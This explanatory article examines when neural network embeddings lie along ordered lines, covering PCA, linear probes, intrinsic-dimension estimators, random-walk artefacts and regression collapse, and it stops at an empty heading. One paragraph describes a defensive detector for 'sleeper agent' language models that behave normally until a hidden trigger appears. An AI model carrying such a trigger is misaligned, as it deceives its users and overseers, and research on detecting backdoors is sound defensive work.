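# When Learned Representations Lie on a Line: Ordered, Low-Dimensional Structure in Neural Network Embeddings

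## What it means for representations to lie on a line

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Because the layers work only on numbers, a network must represent each word, date or picture as a list of numbers, called a vector. This vector is the item's representation, or embedding. Its numbers are coordinates that give the item a position in a space, and the positions of related items form a shape.

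Researchers have found sets of items whose vectors fall along a single line or curve in a high-dimensional space, in order of size, date or rank. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small networks to compare items from a hidden ranking, using only pairs of immediate neighbours, and found that the items' vectors lay along one axis in almost exactly the hidden order. Such results need careful interpretation, because several unrelated processes produce lines and the same line is compatible with quite different facts about the network.

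### Vectors and the room they have

Some representations are stored in a lookup table. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) write the table of a word-embedding model as a matrix with one row for each of the V words in the vocabulary and d numbers in each row. Other representations are the activity of a layer, the numbers that the layer outputs while the network processes the item. The dimension d is 32 in most of Singh's small networks and 3,072 in a commercial text-embedding model that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) examined in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*.

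In a lookup table, each row has its own parameters, so training can move one item's vector without moving the others. N points span at most N − 1 dimensions, so once d reaches N − 1, the table can hold any arrangement of N points that is possible in a flat space of any dimension. For the ten digits, nine dimensions are enough. Layer activity is more constrained because shared weights compute all the vectors from the inputs, but theorists often treat these vectors as if they could also move independently. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024), for example, analyses a model in which the last layer's vectors are free variables.

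An embedding can have too few dimensions to satisfy all the requirements placed on it. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) considers requirements of the form "x lies closer to y than to z". It proves that, for a random set of these whose size is proportional to D times the number of items, with probability at least one half no embedding in roughly ε²D dimensions satisfies more than a fraction ½ + ε of them. For small ε, that is hardly better than chance. Twelve months or ten digits in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nowhere near that limit, so if they lie on a line, a lack of dimensions is not the reason.

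To find the shape that a set of vectors makes, researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector from each item's vector, then finds the direction along which the items' positions vary most. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If v₁, v₂, … are the variances along these directions, the first-component share is v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + …), which equals 1 exactly when all the points lie on one straight line. PCA doesn't use labels such as the items' ranks or dates.

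To train a linear probe, the experimenter collects representations h labelled with their correct values y (years, say) and fits a weighted sum, ŷ = w·h + b, by regression. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, describes the version for categories, in which a further function turns the sum into probabilities. If the probe does well on items left out of the fitting, that is evidence that the property is linearly readable from the representation.

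Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the parameters θ to the loss J that training minimises. *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026) gives the new loss as J(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes weight decay as standard in language model training. Among parameter settings that fit the data equally well, it favours the one with the smallest squared size, called the minimum-norm solution. Suppose the rest of the network responds only to an item's position s along one direction. The squared length of the item's vector is then s² plus the squared length of its component at right angles to that direction. This component adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so weight decay shrinks it towards zero, which moves the items' vectors towards a line.

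### Five items in three dimensions

A network might store each of five items, A to E, ranked 1 to 5 in that order, as three numbers. Here are four of the infinitely many ways to place the items.

| | (a) Straight line | (b) Scrambled line | (c) Bent curve | (d) Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | (−2, 2, 2) |
| B | (−1, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | (−1, −0.5, 0) | (−1, −4, −4) |
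| C | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| D | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0) | (1, 4, −4) |
| E | (2, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, −2, 2) |
| First-component share | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Span dimension | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The straight line and the scrambled line consist of the same five points, but the items are assigned to those points differently. PCA does not use the labels, so its output is identical for both. Rank alignment, the correlation between the items' positions on a component and their true order, distinguishes the two. It is 1 for the straight line and exactly 0 for the scrambled line, where the items run B, E, C, A, D.

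On the bent curve, the first coordinate rises steadily from A to E while the second falls and then rises. The distance travelled along the curve is enough to locate an item, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. But the curve bends within a plane, so its span dimension, the number of linear dimensions it occupies, is 2. Neuroscientists, who met the same problem in brain recordings, usually call this the embedding dimension, an awkward name here because "embedding" already means a vector. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, illustrate the distinction with a ring. A single angle locates any point on it, but a flat ring occupies two linear dimensions and a warped one occupies three or more. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) proves that even in simple networks, a single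 underlying variable can occupy more and more linear dimensions as the number of neurons grows, so there is no general limit on the span dimension.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, put both dimensions into one formula. A point on the shape is γ(θ)V + b, where θ holds the intrinsic coordinates, γ maps them to k numbers, and V and b place the k-dimensional figure inside the full space. For the bent curve, θ is a single number t running from −2 to 2, and γ(t) = (t, (t² − 2)/2), so k is 2. The literature calls such shapes manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope", because the strict mathematical definition may not hold for real representations. The word is certainly a stretch for five points, since a curve can be drawn through any five points. Giving them an intrinsic dimension of 1 assumes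 that further items, with ranks in between, would land on the same curve.

PCA measures the span of the data, not its intrinsic dimension. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) stresses that the number of components a linear method needs is only an upper limit on the number of underlying variables. A deep enough bend can also keep the first principal component from preserving the order of the points. If the second coordinate of the bent curve were twice as large, it would have more variance than the first, and A and E would coincide on the first principal component.

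The first coordinate of the cloud still preserves the order perfectly, but it holds only about 9 per cent of the variance. The other two coordinates each hold more variance and have no correlation with rank. Singh found a milder case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model. The digit 0 lies so far from the digits 1 to 9 that the first principal component mostly captures this gap, and the order of the digits appears on the second, with a correlation of about 0.81.

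A linear probe for rank can use the formula "first coordinate plus 3", which gives every rank without error on the straight line, on the bent curve and in the cloud. On the scrambled line, the best linear formula is to predict 3 every time. A perfect probe score therefore shows that some direction is ordered, but not whether the items lie on a line, on a curve or throughout the space. This also applies to real language models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, could read the number of characters in a line of text from the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985, although the counts lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions.

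Representations in real models can also lie in order along a bent curve. Modell and colleagues took the representations of the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and ranked them by distance along the curve they form. The ranking matched calendar order almost perfectly (Spearman correlation above 0.99).

### Concentration, order and use

Papers in this area tend to conflate three claims, though none implies the next. The first is that the vectors concentrate on a line. The second is that the line is ordered, so that position along it follows rank, size or date. The third and strongest is that the network uses the line to compute, so that its answers depend on an item's position along it.

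The items on the scrambled line are concentrated along it but out of order. Items can also be in order without the network using that order. In the straight-line example, suppose the next layer receives each vector h only through the weighted sum w·h, with w = (0, 1, 0). The sum is 0 for all five items, so their order, though perfect, has no effect on what the network does.

Something similar happens in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, on a counting task. A probe could read the count accurately from the final-layer vectors of the patches that show objects. However, activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with chosen values to see whether the output changes, showed that those vectors no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, patching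 the vectors flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by splitting activity into many separate features and ranking them by their weight in a probe and by their effect on the output. Many of the features with large weights in the probe have little influence on the output, although a smaller group is important for both. Barez and colleagues suggest that unused information can be left over from earlier processing.

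A network can also use an order without concentrating its embeddings along a line. If it stores its items as the cloud and reads them with w = (1, 0, 0), it gets every comparison right. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying any invertible linear transformation to the word embeddings and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves an identical model. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of the cloud by 20 and dividing the matching weight by 20 keeps all outputs the same, but raises the first-component share from 0.53 to 0.98 and makes the rank alignment perfect. Whether a network has a line therefore depends partly on how training divided the work between embeddings and weights, which pressures such as weight decay affect.

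Singh's paper is a fair example of how these claims get confused. The abstract offers "a mechanistic account of transitive inference", the ability to conclude that A ranks above C after learning only that A ranks above B and B above C. The measurements support concentration and order, but Singh acknowledges that the observations about use are correlational and leaves interventions to future work.

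### Where lines come from, and why it matters

At least four mechanisms can push representations towards a line or an ordered curve. When a network predicts a single number, the vectors in its last layer contract onto one dimension, as *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* reports. When a network learns to compare items, it needs only one score per item, and weight decay removes the other dimensions. When it learns from text, words for nearby dates or quantities appear in similar contexts, and Karkada and colleagues derive ordered curves from that regularity alone. Representations can also degenerate. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) reports that the output of attention without the other parts of a transformer loses rank rapidly with depth, which leaves the token vectors with almost no independent directions.

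How a line arose affects what an observer can infer from it. The statistics of text can produce an order whether or not the model uses it. A degenerate collapse is damage. In the deep networks of *Force without transmission* (2026), every untreated collapse was still present 4,000 training steps later. An observer who saw only a high first-component share could mistake a collapse for a neat internal scale.

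How much of this matters depends on what one wants to do with the model. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input. The detector measures an input's position along one direction in the model's activity. This position separates triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99 per cent where guessing would score 50. That is enough for an alarm, which needs only a readable signal. An engineer who hoped to suppress the behaviour by pushing the activity back along the same direction would also need evidence that the model uses that direction, which a high detection score does not provide.

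## How a line is detected, and how the measurements mislead

Evidence that representations are concentrated or ordered usually consists of one or two summary statistics. These are easy to compute, but each ignores some important differences. With only ten or twelve items, some of them are also high when there is no ordered line.

### The statistics

The first-component share depends only on the largest variance, v₁, and the total. The participation ratio also depends on how the other components divide the rest:

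PR = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

If D of the variances are equal and the others are zero, the participation ratio is D, so it works as a soft count of the linear dimensions the vectors occupy. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tiny variance in one more dimension barely changes the participation ratio, but increases the exact number of occupied dimensions by one.

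Rank alignment comes in two versions. If pᵢ is the position on a component of the item with rank i, and p̄ and ī are the averages, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(i − ī) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(i − ī)²]

Spearman's correlation replaces each position with its rank. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)), where N is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between an item's rank on the component and its true rank. Five items at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are in perfect order, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but Pearson's is 0.93 because the gaps are uneven. The direction of a PCA component is arbitrary, so only the absolute value of the correlation matters.

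For the leave-one-out probe R², the experimenter fits a linear probe to all the items except one, predicts the rank of the missing item, and repeats this for every item. If yᵢ is the true rank and ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the prediction of the probe that never saw item i, then

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect score is 1. A probe that learned nothing and always predicted the average rank of the remaining items would score 1 − (N/(N − 1))² rather than 0, which is about −0.23 for N = 10 items.

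For the five-item straight line, scrambled line, bent curve and cloud, these statistics come out as follows:

| | Straight line | Scrambled line | Bent curve | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-component share | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| Rank alignment on the first component | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out probe R² | 1 | −1.88 | 1 | 1 |

The participation ratio, like the share, is the same for the ordered and the scrambled line, and its value for the bent curve falls between those for a line and a plane. Rank alignment on the first component misses the order in the cloud because that order lies on the third component, and only the probe detects it. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show how much PCA can leave out by plotting three sets of points with identical principal components: a single blob,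 several separate blobs, and a dinosaur drawn as one continuous line.

### Counting coordinates on a curve

To recognise a bent curve as one-dimensional, a method has to work with small neighbourhoods, in which the curve is nearly straight. The TwoNN estimator, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points lie scattered at random, with locally constant density, on a surface of intrinsic dimension d, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows the law

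P(μ ≤ m) = 1 − m⁻ᵈ

In d dimensions, the volume within a given distance of a point grows as the dth power of that distance. The volume out to the nearest neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and second neighbours are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. If μ is the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first, the ratio of the shell's volume to the inner volume is R = μᵈ − 1, and it satisfies P(R ≤ x) = x/(1 + x). Substituting x = mᵈ − 1 gives P(μ ≤ m) = 1 − m⁻ᵈ. On a curve, half of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

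To estimate d, one sorts the N ratios, sets F = i/N for the i-th smallest, and plots −log(1 − F) against log μ. The points should fall near a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because these can make the fit unstable. They estimated d as 2.01 from 2,500 points on a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

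*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used TwoNN to find curvature that a linear measure had missed. In one of the networks studied, which predict control signals for simulated robots, the last-layer vectors had an intrinsic dimension of about 3.6. Four principal components fitted to the whole set left an error of 0.084, whereas four fitted separately to each point's 64 nearest neighbours left only 0.00035. The vectors therefore lay on a surface nearly flat at close range but curved overall.

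Ten digits or twelve months are too few for this method. Facco and colleagues tested its convergence on sets of 20 to 25,000 points, and they note that at very small N the estimate falls towards 1, since two points always lie on a line. The method also assumes random spacing, but items on an ideal number line are evenly spaced. Each interior item then has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so μ = 1, the value expected in infinitely many dimensions. In large samples, noise raises the estimate because it spreads points in every direction at short range. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by using more distant neighbours.

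The participation ratio is also biased. Chun and colleagues show that with P items and Q coordinates, the measured value is roughly the reciprocal of 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where γ is the true value. With 50 items, 1,000 coordinates and a true value of 50, the result would be about 24, so small samples look lower-dimensional than they should. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the opposite bias, which arises because researchers often average an item's vector over many contexts. The noise that remains after averaging points in all directions and raises the participation ratio. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of seven hundred among the networks in that paper, so the bias could easily be mistaken for a real difference between them. Both papers remove the noise by combining two independent sets of measurements, whose errors are unrelated.

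### The random walk

Suppose each item's vector is the previous item's vector plus a step in a random direction. Neighbours then resemble each other, and PCA finds a long, ordered axis even though the sequence has no overall direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived this result in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* to interpret plots of how a network's parameters move during training, but the mathematics applies to any ordered list of vectors.

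Let x_t be the sum of the first t steps, each of length 1, in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. Random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of two positions simply counts the steps they share:

x_s · x_t ≈ min(s, t)

After centring, the eigenvectors of this n × n table of inner products give the items' positions on the principal components, and the eigenvalues give the variances, up to a constant factor. Taking differences twice along the list undoes the summing of steps. For a long walk, an eigenvector u(t) with eigenvalue λ therefore satisfies

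−u″(t) = u(t)/λ, with u′ = 0 at both ends

The solutions are cosine waves, u_k(t) = cos(πkt/n) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with eigenvalues λ_k = n²/(π²k²). The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so the eigenvalues add up to n²/6. The share of component k is

λ_k / Σλ = 6/(π²k²)

The first component thus accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give the total as n(n + 1)/2, which is the figure for uncentred positions, but their shares are correct because they require them to add up to 1.) For a walk of ten points, the first component's exact share is 62 per cent. For ten unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space, each of nine components would account for only about 11 per cent.

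The positions on the first component follow half a cosine wave, so they move in one direction along the list. Their correlation with rank is 1 by Spearman's measure and 0.99 by Pearson's. On the second component the positions go one way and then return, so a plot of the two components shows a smooth arch, much like the horseshoe curves that ordered words form in language models.

Leaving out one item at a time does not reveal the walk either. When there are more dimensions than items, many probes fit the remaining items exactly, and the standard choice is the one with the smallest weights. If an interior item is left out, this probe splits the rank difference between its two neighbours equally over the two steps between them, so it predicts the missing rank exactly. Only the predictions for the two end items are wrong, by one rank each. For ten items, the leave-one-out R² is 1 − 2/82.5, or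 0.98.

Two other checks separate a walk from a line. The first is how distance grows with rank. On an evenly spaced line, the distance between items k ranks apart is proportional to k, but in a random walk it grows only as √k, because the steps are perpendicular. The second is to fit a probe without the items at one end, then test it on them. If the digits formed a random walk, a probe fitted to 0 to 6 would predict 6 for each of 7, 8 and 9, because the later steps are perpendicular to the earlier ones. On a straight line it would predict all three correctly. A first-component share well above 61 per cent also counts against a pure walk. If the steps have a constant drift, the first component of a long walk lies along the drift.

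This effect has misled researchers. *The purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes plotting the top two components of a sampling process in a network, seeing a smooth, structured picture, and concluding that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction. A simulated random walk later produced similar pictures. Dyer and Kording, commenting on work by Maxwell Shinn, make the broader point that PCA extracts wave-shaped components from any data that vary smoothly in time or space.

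The order in a random walk is real, since neighbours are more similar than distant items. But a high share and a near-perfect rank alignment are evidence only of that local similarity, which is a much weaker property than having a single direction for rank.

### Probes with more dimensions than items

A linear probe on d-dimensional vectors has d weights and a constant. It can fit any labels exactly if there are at most d + 1 items and no accidental dependencies among their vectors. Ten digits in a layer with more than a thousand dimensions meet this condition. A probe can fit any of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the digits, so an R² of 1 on the items used for fitting provides no information about the model.

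A probe can fit thousands of training examples and still fail on new ones. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes on 4,000 tokens and tested them on 1,000 others. One probe, which predicted the order of magnitude of numbers in web text from the activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B, had an R² of 0.99 on the training tokens and −2.92 on the test tokens. Other probes predicted bracket depth, the number of brackets open at a given point in a text. They classified at least 99 per cent of the training tokens correctly but only 53 to 57 per cent of the test tokens. Guessing would be expected to get 9 per cent right, so depth is still partly readable. Bassi and Tomar suspect that these probes relied on particular bracket characters that happened to occur at particular depths in the training tokens.

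### Outliers and shared means

A single vector far from the rest can dominate the first principal component. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove that, for uncentred vectors, if one vector has squared length M and the squared lengths of the others add up to R, the leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In the middle layers of many language models, the vector of the first token in a text grows a thousand or more times longer than usual, so the data appear to lie almost entirely along one direction. In Llama 3 8B, removing the contribution that makes this vector so long removed most of the apparent concentration.

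A large component common to all the vectors has the same effect if the researcher skips centring. Subtracting the average removes the common component but not an outlier.

Outliers also affect rank alignment, especially when the outlier is the first or last item in the order. If an axis separates the first of ten items from the other nine and places those nine at the same point, its rank alignment is 0.52, even though it contains no information about the order of the nine. With twelve items, the figure is 0.48.

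The bracket-depth results of Bassi and Tomar may be an example of this. In all three of their models, the first component holds more than 90 per cent of the variance among the average vectors for depths 0 to 10, and they describe the result as a one-dimensional manifold. But in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 points elsewhere. That gap alone would be expected to produce a high share, so the share is weak evidence that the model arranges the deeper levels along a scale. Averaging also hides the spread within each depth. As Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, the averages can lie close to a line even when the individual tokens don't.

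### Digits, months and sizes in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Singh's measurements on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B show how these problems combine. Singh gave the model the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and a list of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic", one item at a time and without the usual start token. If a word split into several tokens, Singh averaged their vectors. Singh then applied PCA and a leave-one-out probe at each layer, and reported the best rank alignment among the top three components.

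The digits are the most convincing case, even though the outlying 0 pushes their order onto the second component. A simple model shows that this is plausible. Suppose 1 to 9 lie evenly spaced on a line and 0 sits off to the side, level with the 5. Once 0 is more than about 8.2 digit-spacings away, the first component separates it from the other digits. The second component then has a rank alignment of 0.85, although 1 to 9 are in perfect order. The usual test for a correlation is t = r√[(N − 2)/(1 − r²)], with N − 2 degrees of freedom. For the measured r of 0.81 and ten items, t is 3.9 and the two-sided p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong in either direction if the order were random, is about 0.005. Allowing for a choice among three components raises it to just over 0.01, so a random order is an unlikely explanation. But the test doesn't exclude a random walk, which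 would produce an even stronger correlation.

For the months, r is 0.41. With twelve items, t is 1.42 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.186, so roughly one random order in five would correlate at least as strongly with a single component. If the researcher can choose the best of three components, the probability of a match at least this strong by chance is 1 − (1 − 0.186)³, or about 46 per cent, treating the components as independent. To reach the 5 per cent threshold, twelve items need a correlation of about 0.58 on a component chosen in advance, or about 0.67 on the best of three. An axis that only separated January from the other months would give a correlation higher than 0.41.

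Singh interprets the low figure as a sign that the months form a cycle, which a straight line cannot represent faithfully because December must be next to both November and January. Other research supports a circular arrangement. Karkada and colleagues derive a circle for the months from the statistics of text. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) finds circles for months and weekdays in language models and shows that two models use them for calendar arithmetic. But a weak correlation is poor evidence for a circle, because unrelated vectors would also produce one.

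The correlations may even be evidence against a clean circle. Twelve months evenly spaced around a circle have equal variance in every direction within its plane, so PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane. Depending on the axis, the correlation with month number can be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The squared correlations on two perpendicular axes always add up to 0.63, so at least one of the two correlations must be 0.56 or higher. If the first two components contained such a circle, the highest of the three correlations could not be as low as 0.41. A direct test would fit probes for cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), where m is the month number, and check whether December lies next to January.

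Even then, twelve points don't show what lies between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines the gaps between weekdays with 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", and compares the resulting vectors with a fitted ring.

The size adjectives are harder to judge. Singh first says that the digits were recovered most cleanly of the three sets and the sizes only moderately well, but later ranks the sizes above the digits. The "true" order is also partly the experimenter's choice, because English has no fixed order for "little" and "small".

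Presenting the items alone can also distort the measurements, because a token's position in the input affects its representation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested nearly every token in the vocabularies of seven language models. In each model, more than 98 per cent of tokens produced enormous values in a few coordinates of the middle layers when they came first in the input. These values are nearly the same for every token and can hide the differences between items. When a word splits into two tokens, only one of them comes first, so averaging the two roughly halves the enormous values and moves the word far away from single-token words. This may have affected Singh's results, but it has not been confirmed, since the seven models include the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 but not the 1.5B version. It could also explain why the leave-one-out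 R² for digits falls below zero in the middle layers, which Singh attributes to the outlying 0.

Finally, Singh compared the probe directions for the three sets and found them nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.2 at every layer. Singh concludes that the model has no general direction for "more" and "less". But probes fitted to about ten items in more than a thousand dimensions are very imprecise. Even if the three sets shared one true axis, fitted directions that each had a cosine of 0.4 with it and unrelated errors would have cosines of only 0.16 with each other.

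A better test is whether a probe trained on digits can order the sizes. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a similar test of transfer between conditions. Its comparison data come from shuffling the coordinates separately within each condition, which preserves each condition's statistics but destroys any direction the conditions share.

### A procedure

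These checks fit together into a procedure for a claim that a model stores a set of items along an ordered line.

1. **Fix the items, their order and the layers in advance.** Put each item into several sentences so that it is never the first token, and average over the sentences. If the order is cyclic, test for a circle instead of a line.

2. **Look at several components.** After centring, report the variance and the rank alignment for at least the first three, with and without the most distant item. Compare the first-component share with 1/(N − 1), the value for unrelated vectors, and with the 61 per cent of a random walk. Then check whether distances in the full space grow as k or as √k.

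3. **Run a permutation test.** Shuffle the ranks among the items many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including any choice of component or layer. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reruns its entire probing protocol in this way. If b of B shuffles do at least as well as the true order, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), the formula that *ParaGeo* (2026) uses. With 1,000 shuffles it cannot fall below about 0.001. The shuffling must treat an item as one unit, however many sentences it appears in. Otherwise ten digits in a hundred sentences would count as a thousand independent observations.

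4. **Predict held-out items.** Leave out single items first, and compare the R² with 1 − (N/(N − 1))² instead of with zero. Then leave out a run of items at each end, which a random walk should fail and a straight line should pass.

5. **Intervene.** Move an item's vector along the proposed axis, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model's answers change as the new position predicts. Moves of the same size in random directions serve as the control. The outcome has to be the model's own answer. Bassi and Tomar replaced the leading components of their vectors and measured the drop in a probe's accuracy, which shows where the readable information lies but, as they say, not whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

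## Predicting one number: features on a line in regression networks

A regression network predicts quantities, such as a person's age from a photograph, instead of choosing a category. For a single target, its last layer usually computes w·h plus a constant, where h is the vector that the earlier layers produce for the input (its feature) and w is a vector of trained weights. If the predictions are accurate, the features' positions along w must follow the targets. But the features don't have to lie on a line, because they could differ in any direction perpendicular to w without changing the predictions.

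In practice, most of those sideways differences disappear during training. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* named this effect neural regression collapse and gave it three properties. For a network with n targets:

1. The features contract onto the n-dimensional space spanned by their first n principal components.
2. They also contract onto the space spanned by the last layer's n weight vectors.
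3. The lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them approach a pattern that depends on the covariance matrix Σ of the targets. If W is the matrix with these vectors as rows, WWᵀ becomes proportional to Σ^½ − √γ·I, where γ is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix.

With one target, the first two properties mean that every feature lies on a line along w. The third property is trivial because there is only one weight vector.

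The researchers measured the first property by scaling each feature to length 1 and averaging the features' squared distances from the space. With one target, the space is a line and this measure is the average squared sine of the angle between a feature and the line, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to about 6 degrees.

They used six datasets. Three contain the recorded actions of simulated robots, with two or three targets and 1,000 to 10,000 examples. For these they trained four-layer networks with 256 units per layer. Two consist of 600,000 camera images from a driving simulator, with either speed alone or speed and steering angle as targets. The last, UTKFace, has about 25,000 photographs of people aged 1 to 116. For the images they used ResNets, a standard design for image recognition. In all six cases the distances fell towards zero, and the components after the nth had little or no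 variance. In later work, Andriopoulos and colleagues projected the features of a network with six targets onto six principal components, which left an error of only 0.0034.

Only two of the six datasets, speed and age, have a single target. The original measure also doesn't subtract the average feature, so a large component shared by all the features can make them appear to lie on a line. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, removed this ambiguity for the age task by measuring the spread of the features around their average. They again found nearly all of the spread in one dimension.

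### Why the features fall on the weight vector

The usual explanation relies on the unconstrained feature model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced for classification in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The model ignores the layers that compute the features. Training can choose each feature vector freely, but pays a penalty for its length. For M examples with a single target, it minimises

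(1/2M) Σ(w·hᵢ − yᵢ)² + (a/2M) Σ|hᵢ|² + (b/2)|w|²

Here the yᵢ are the targets minus their average, a is the penalty on the features, and b is the penalty on the weights. Let v be the variance of the targets.

A feature has a part along w, at position s, and a part u at right angles to w. The prediction, |w|s, does not depend on u. As with weight decay, u only adds to the penalty, here by a|u|²/2. The best choice is therefore u = 0, which puts every feature on the line through the origin along w.

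**Position.** What remains is to minimise ½(|w|s − y)² + ½as². Setting the derivative to zero gives s = |w|y/(|w|² + a), or in vector form

h = y·w/(|w|² + a)

The position of each feature is thus proportional to its target, which fixes the spacing as well as the order.

**Length of w.** Substituting this h into the total cost leaves

½·av/(|w|² + a) + ½b|w|²

The first term falls as w grows and the second rises. They balance when (|w|² + a)² = va/b, so

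|w|² = √(va/b) − a

This is positive only if v is greater than ab. Otherwise the optimal solution is w = 0 with every feature at zero, and the network predicts the average for every input.

With target variance v = 1 and penalties a = b = 0.01, |w|² is 0.99 and |w|² + a is 1, so h = y·w. An example whose target is one standard deviation above average sits at 0.995 along the line, and the network predicts 0.99 for it. The total loss is 0.00995, compared with 0.5 if all features were zero. Adding a component of length 0.5 perpendicular to the line to every feature would raise the loss by 0.00125, about an eighth, without changing the predictions. If the two penalties were raised together, the line would disappear when they reached 1.

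This is the rare case in which concentration, order and use all hold. The features lie on a line in the order of the targets, and the output depends directly on position, changing by |w|δ when a feature moves by δ along w. The argument about direction works for any loss that depends on the feature only through one weighted sum, not just squared error, so it is also relevant to networks that compare items by a score.

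### How much depends on the penalty

If a and b are both zero, any non-zero w fits the data perfectly with h = y·w/|w|² + u, where u can be any vector at right angles to w. Most of these infinitely many solutions do not put the features on a line. But Andriopoulos and colleagues prove that if both penalties shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio, the solution approaches the one with u = 0. In the model, then, an arbitrarily small penalty is enough for a complete collapse.

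Training stops after a finite time, so the size of the penalty matters. In the free-feature model, gradient descent moves each feature h against (w·h − y)w + ah, up to a constant factor. The error term points along w, so only the penalty acts on the part of h perpendicular to w. If the direction of w is steady, that part shrinks as e⁻ᵃᵗ, where t is training time. It halves in about 69 units of time for a = 0.01, in about 6,900 for a = 0.0001, and never for a = 0. This fits Rangamani and Unal's observation that collapse appears only after the training and test errors have settled.

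The experiments are less clear-cut than the theory, and weight decay is evidently one of several causes of collapse. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* concludes that there is no collapse without weight decay, and that a little weight decay causes it. But its appendix reports a small amount of collapse even with zero weight decay, and attributes this to gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small norms. Andriopoulos and colleagues later produced collapse without weight decay with strong dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also found that deeper networks collapse more under mild weight decay. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated hand and arm with 30 targets, the features collapsed severely without weight decay.

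### Below the last layer

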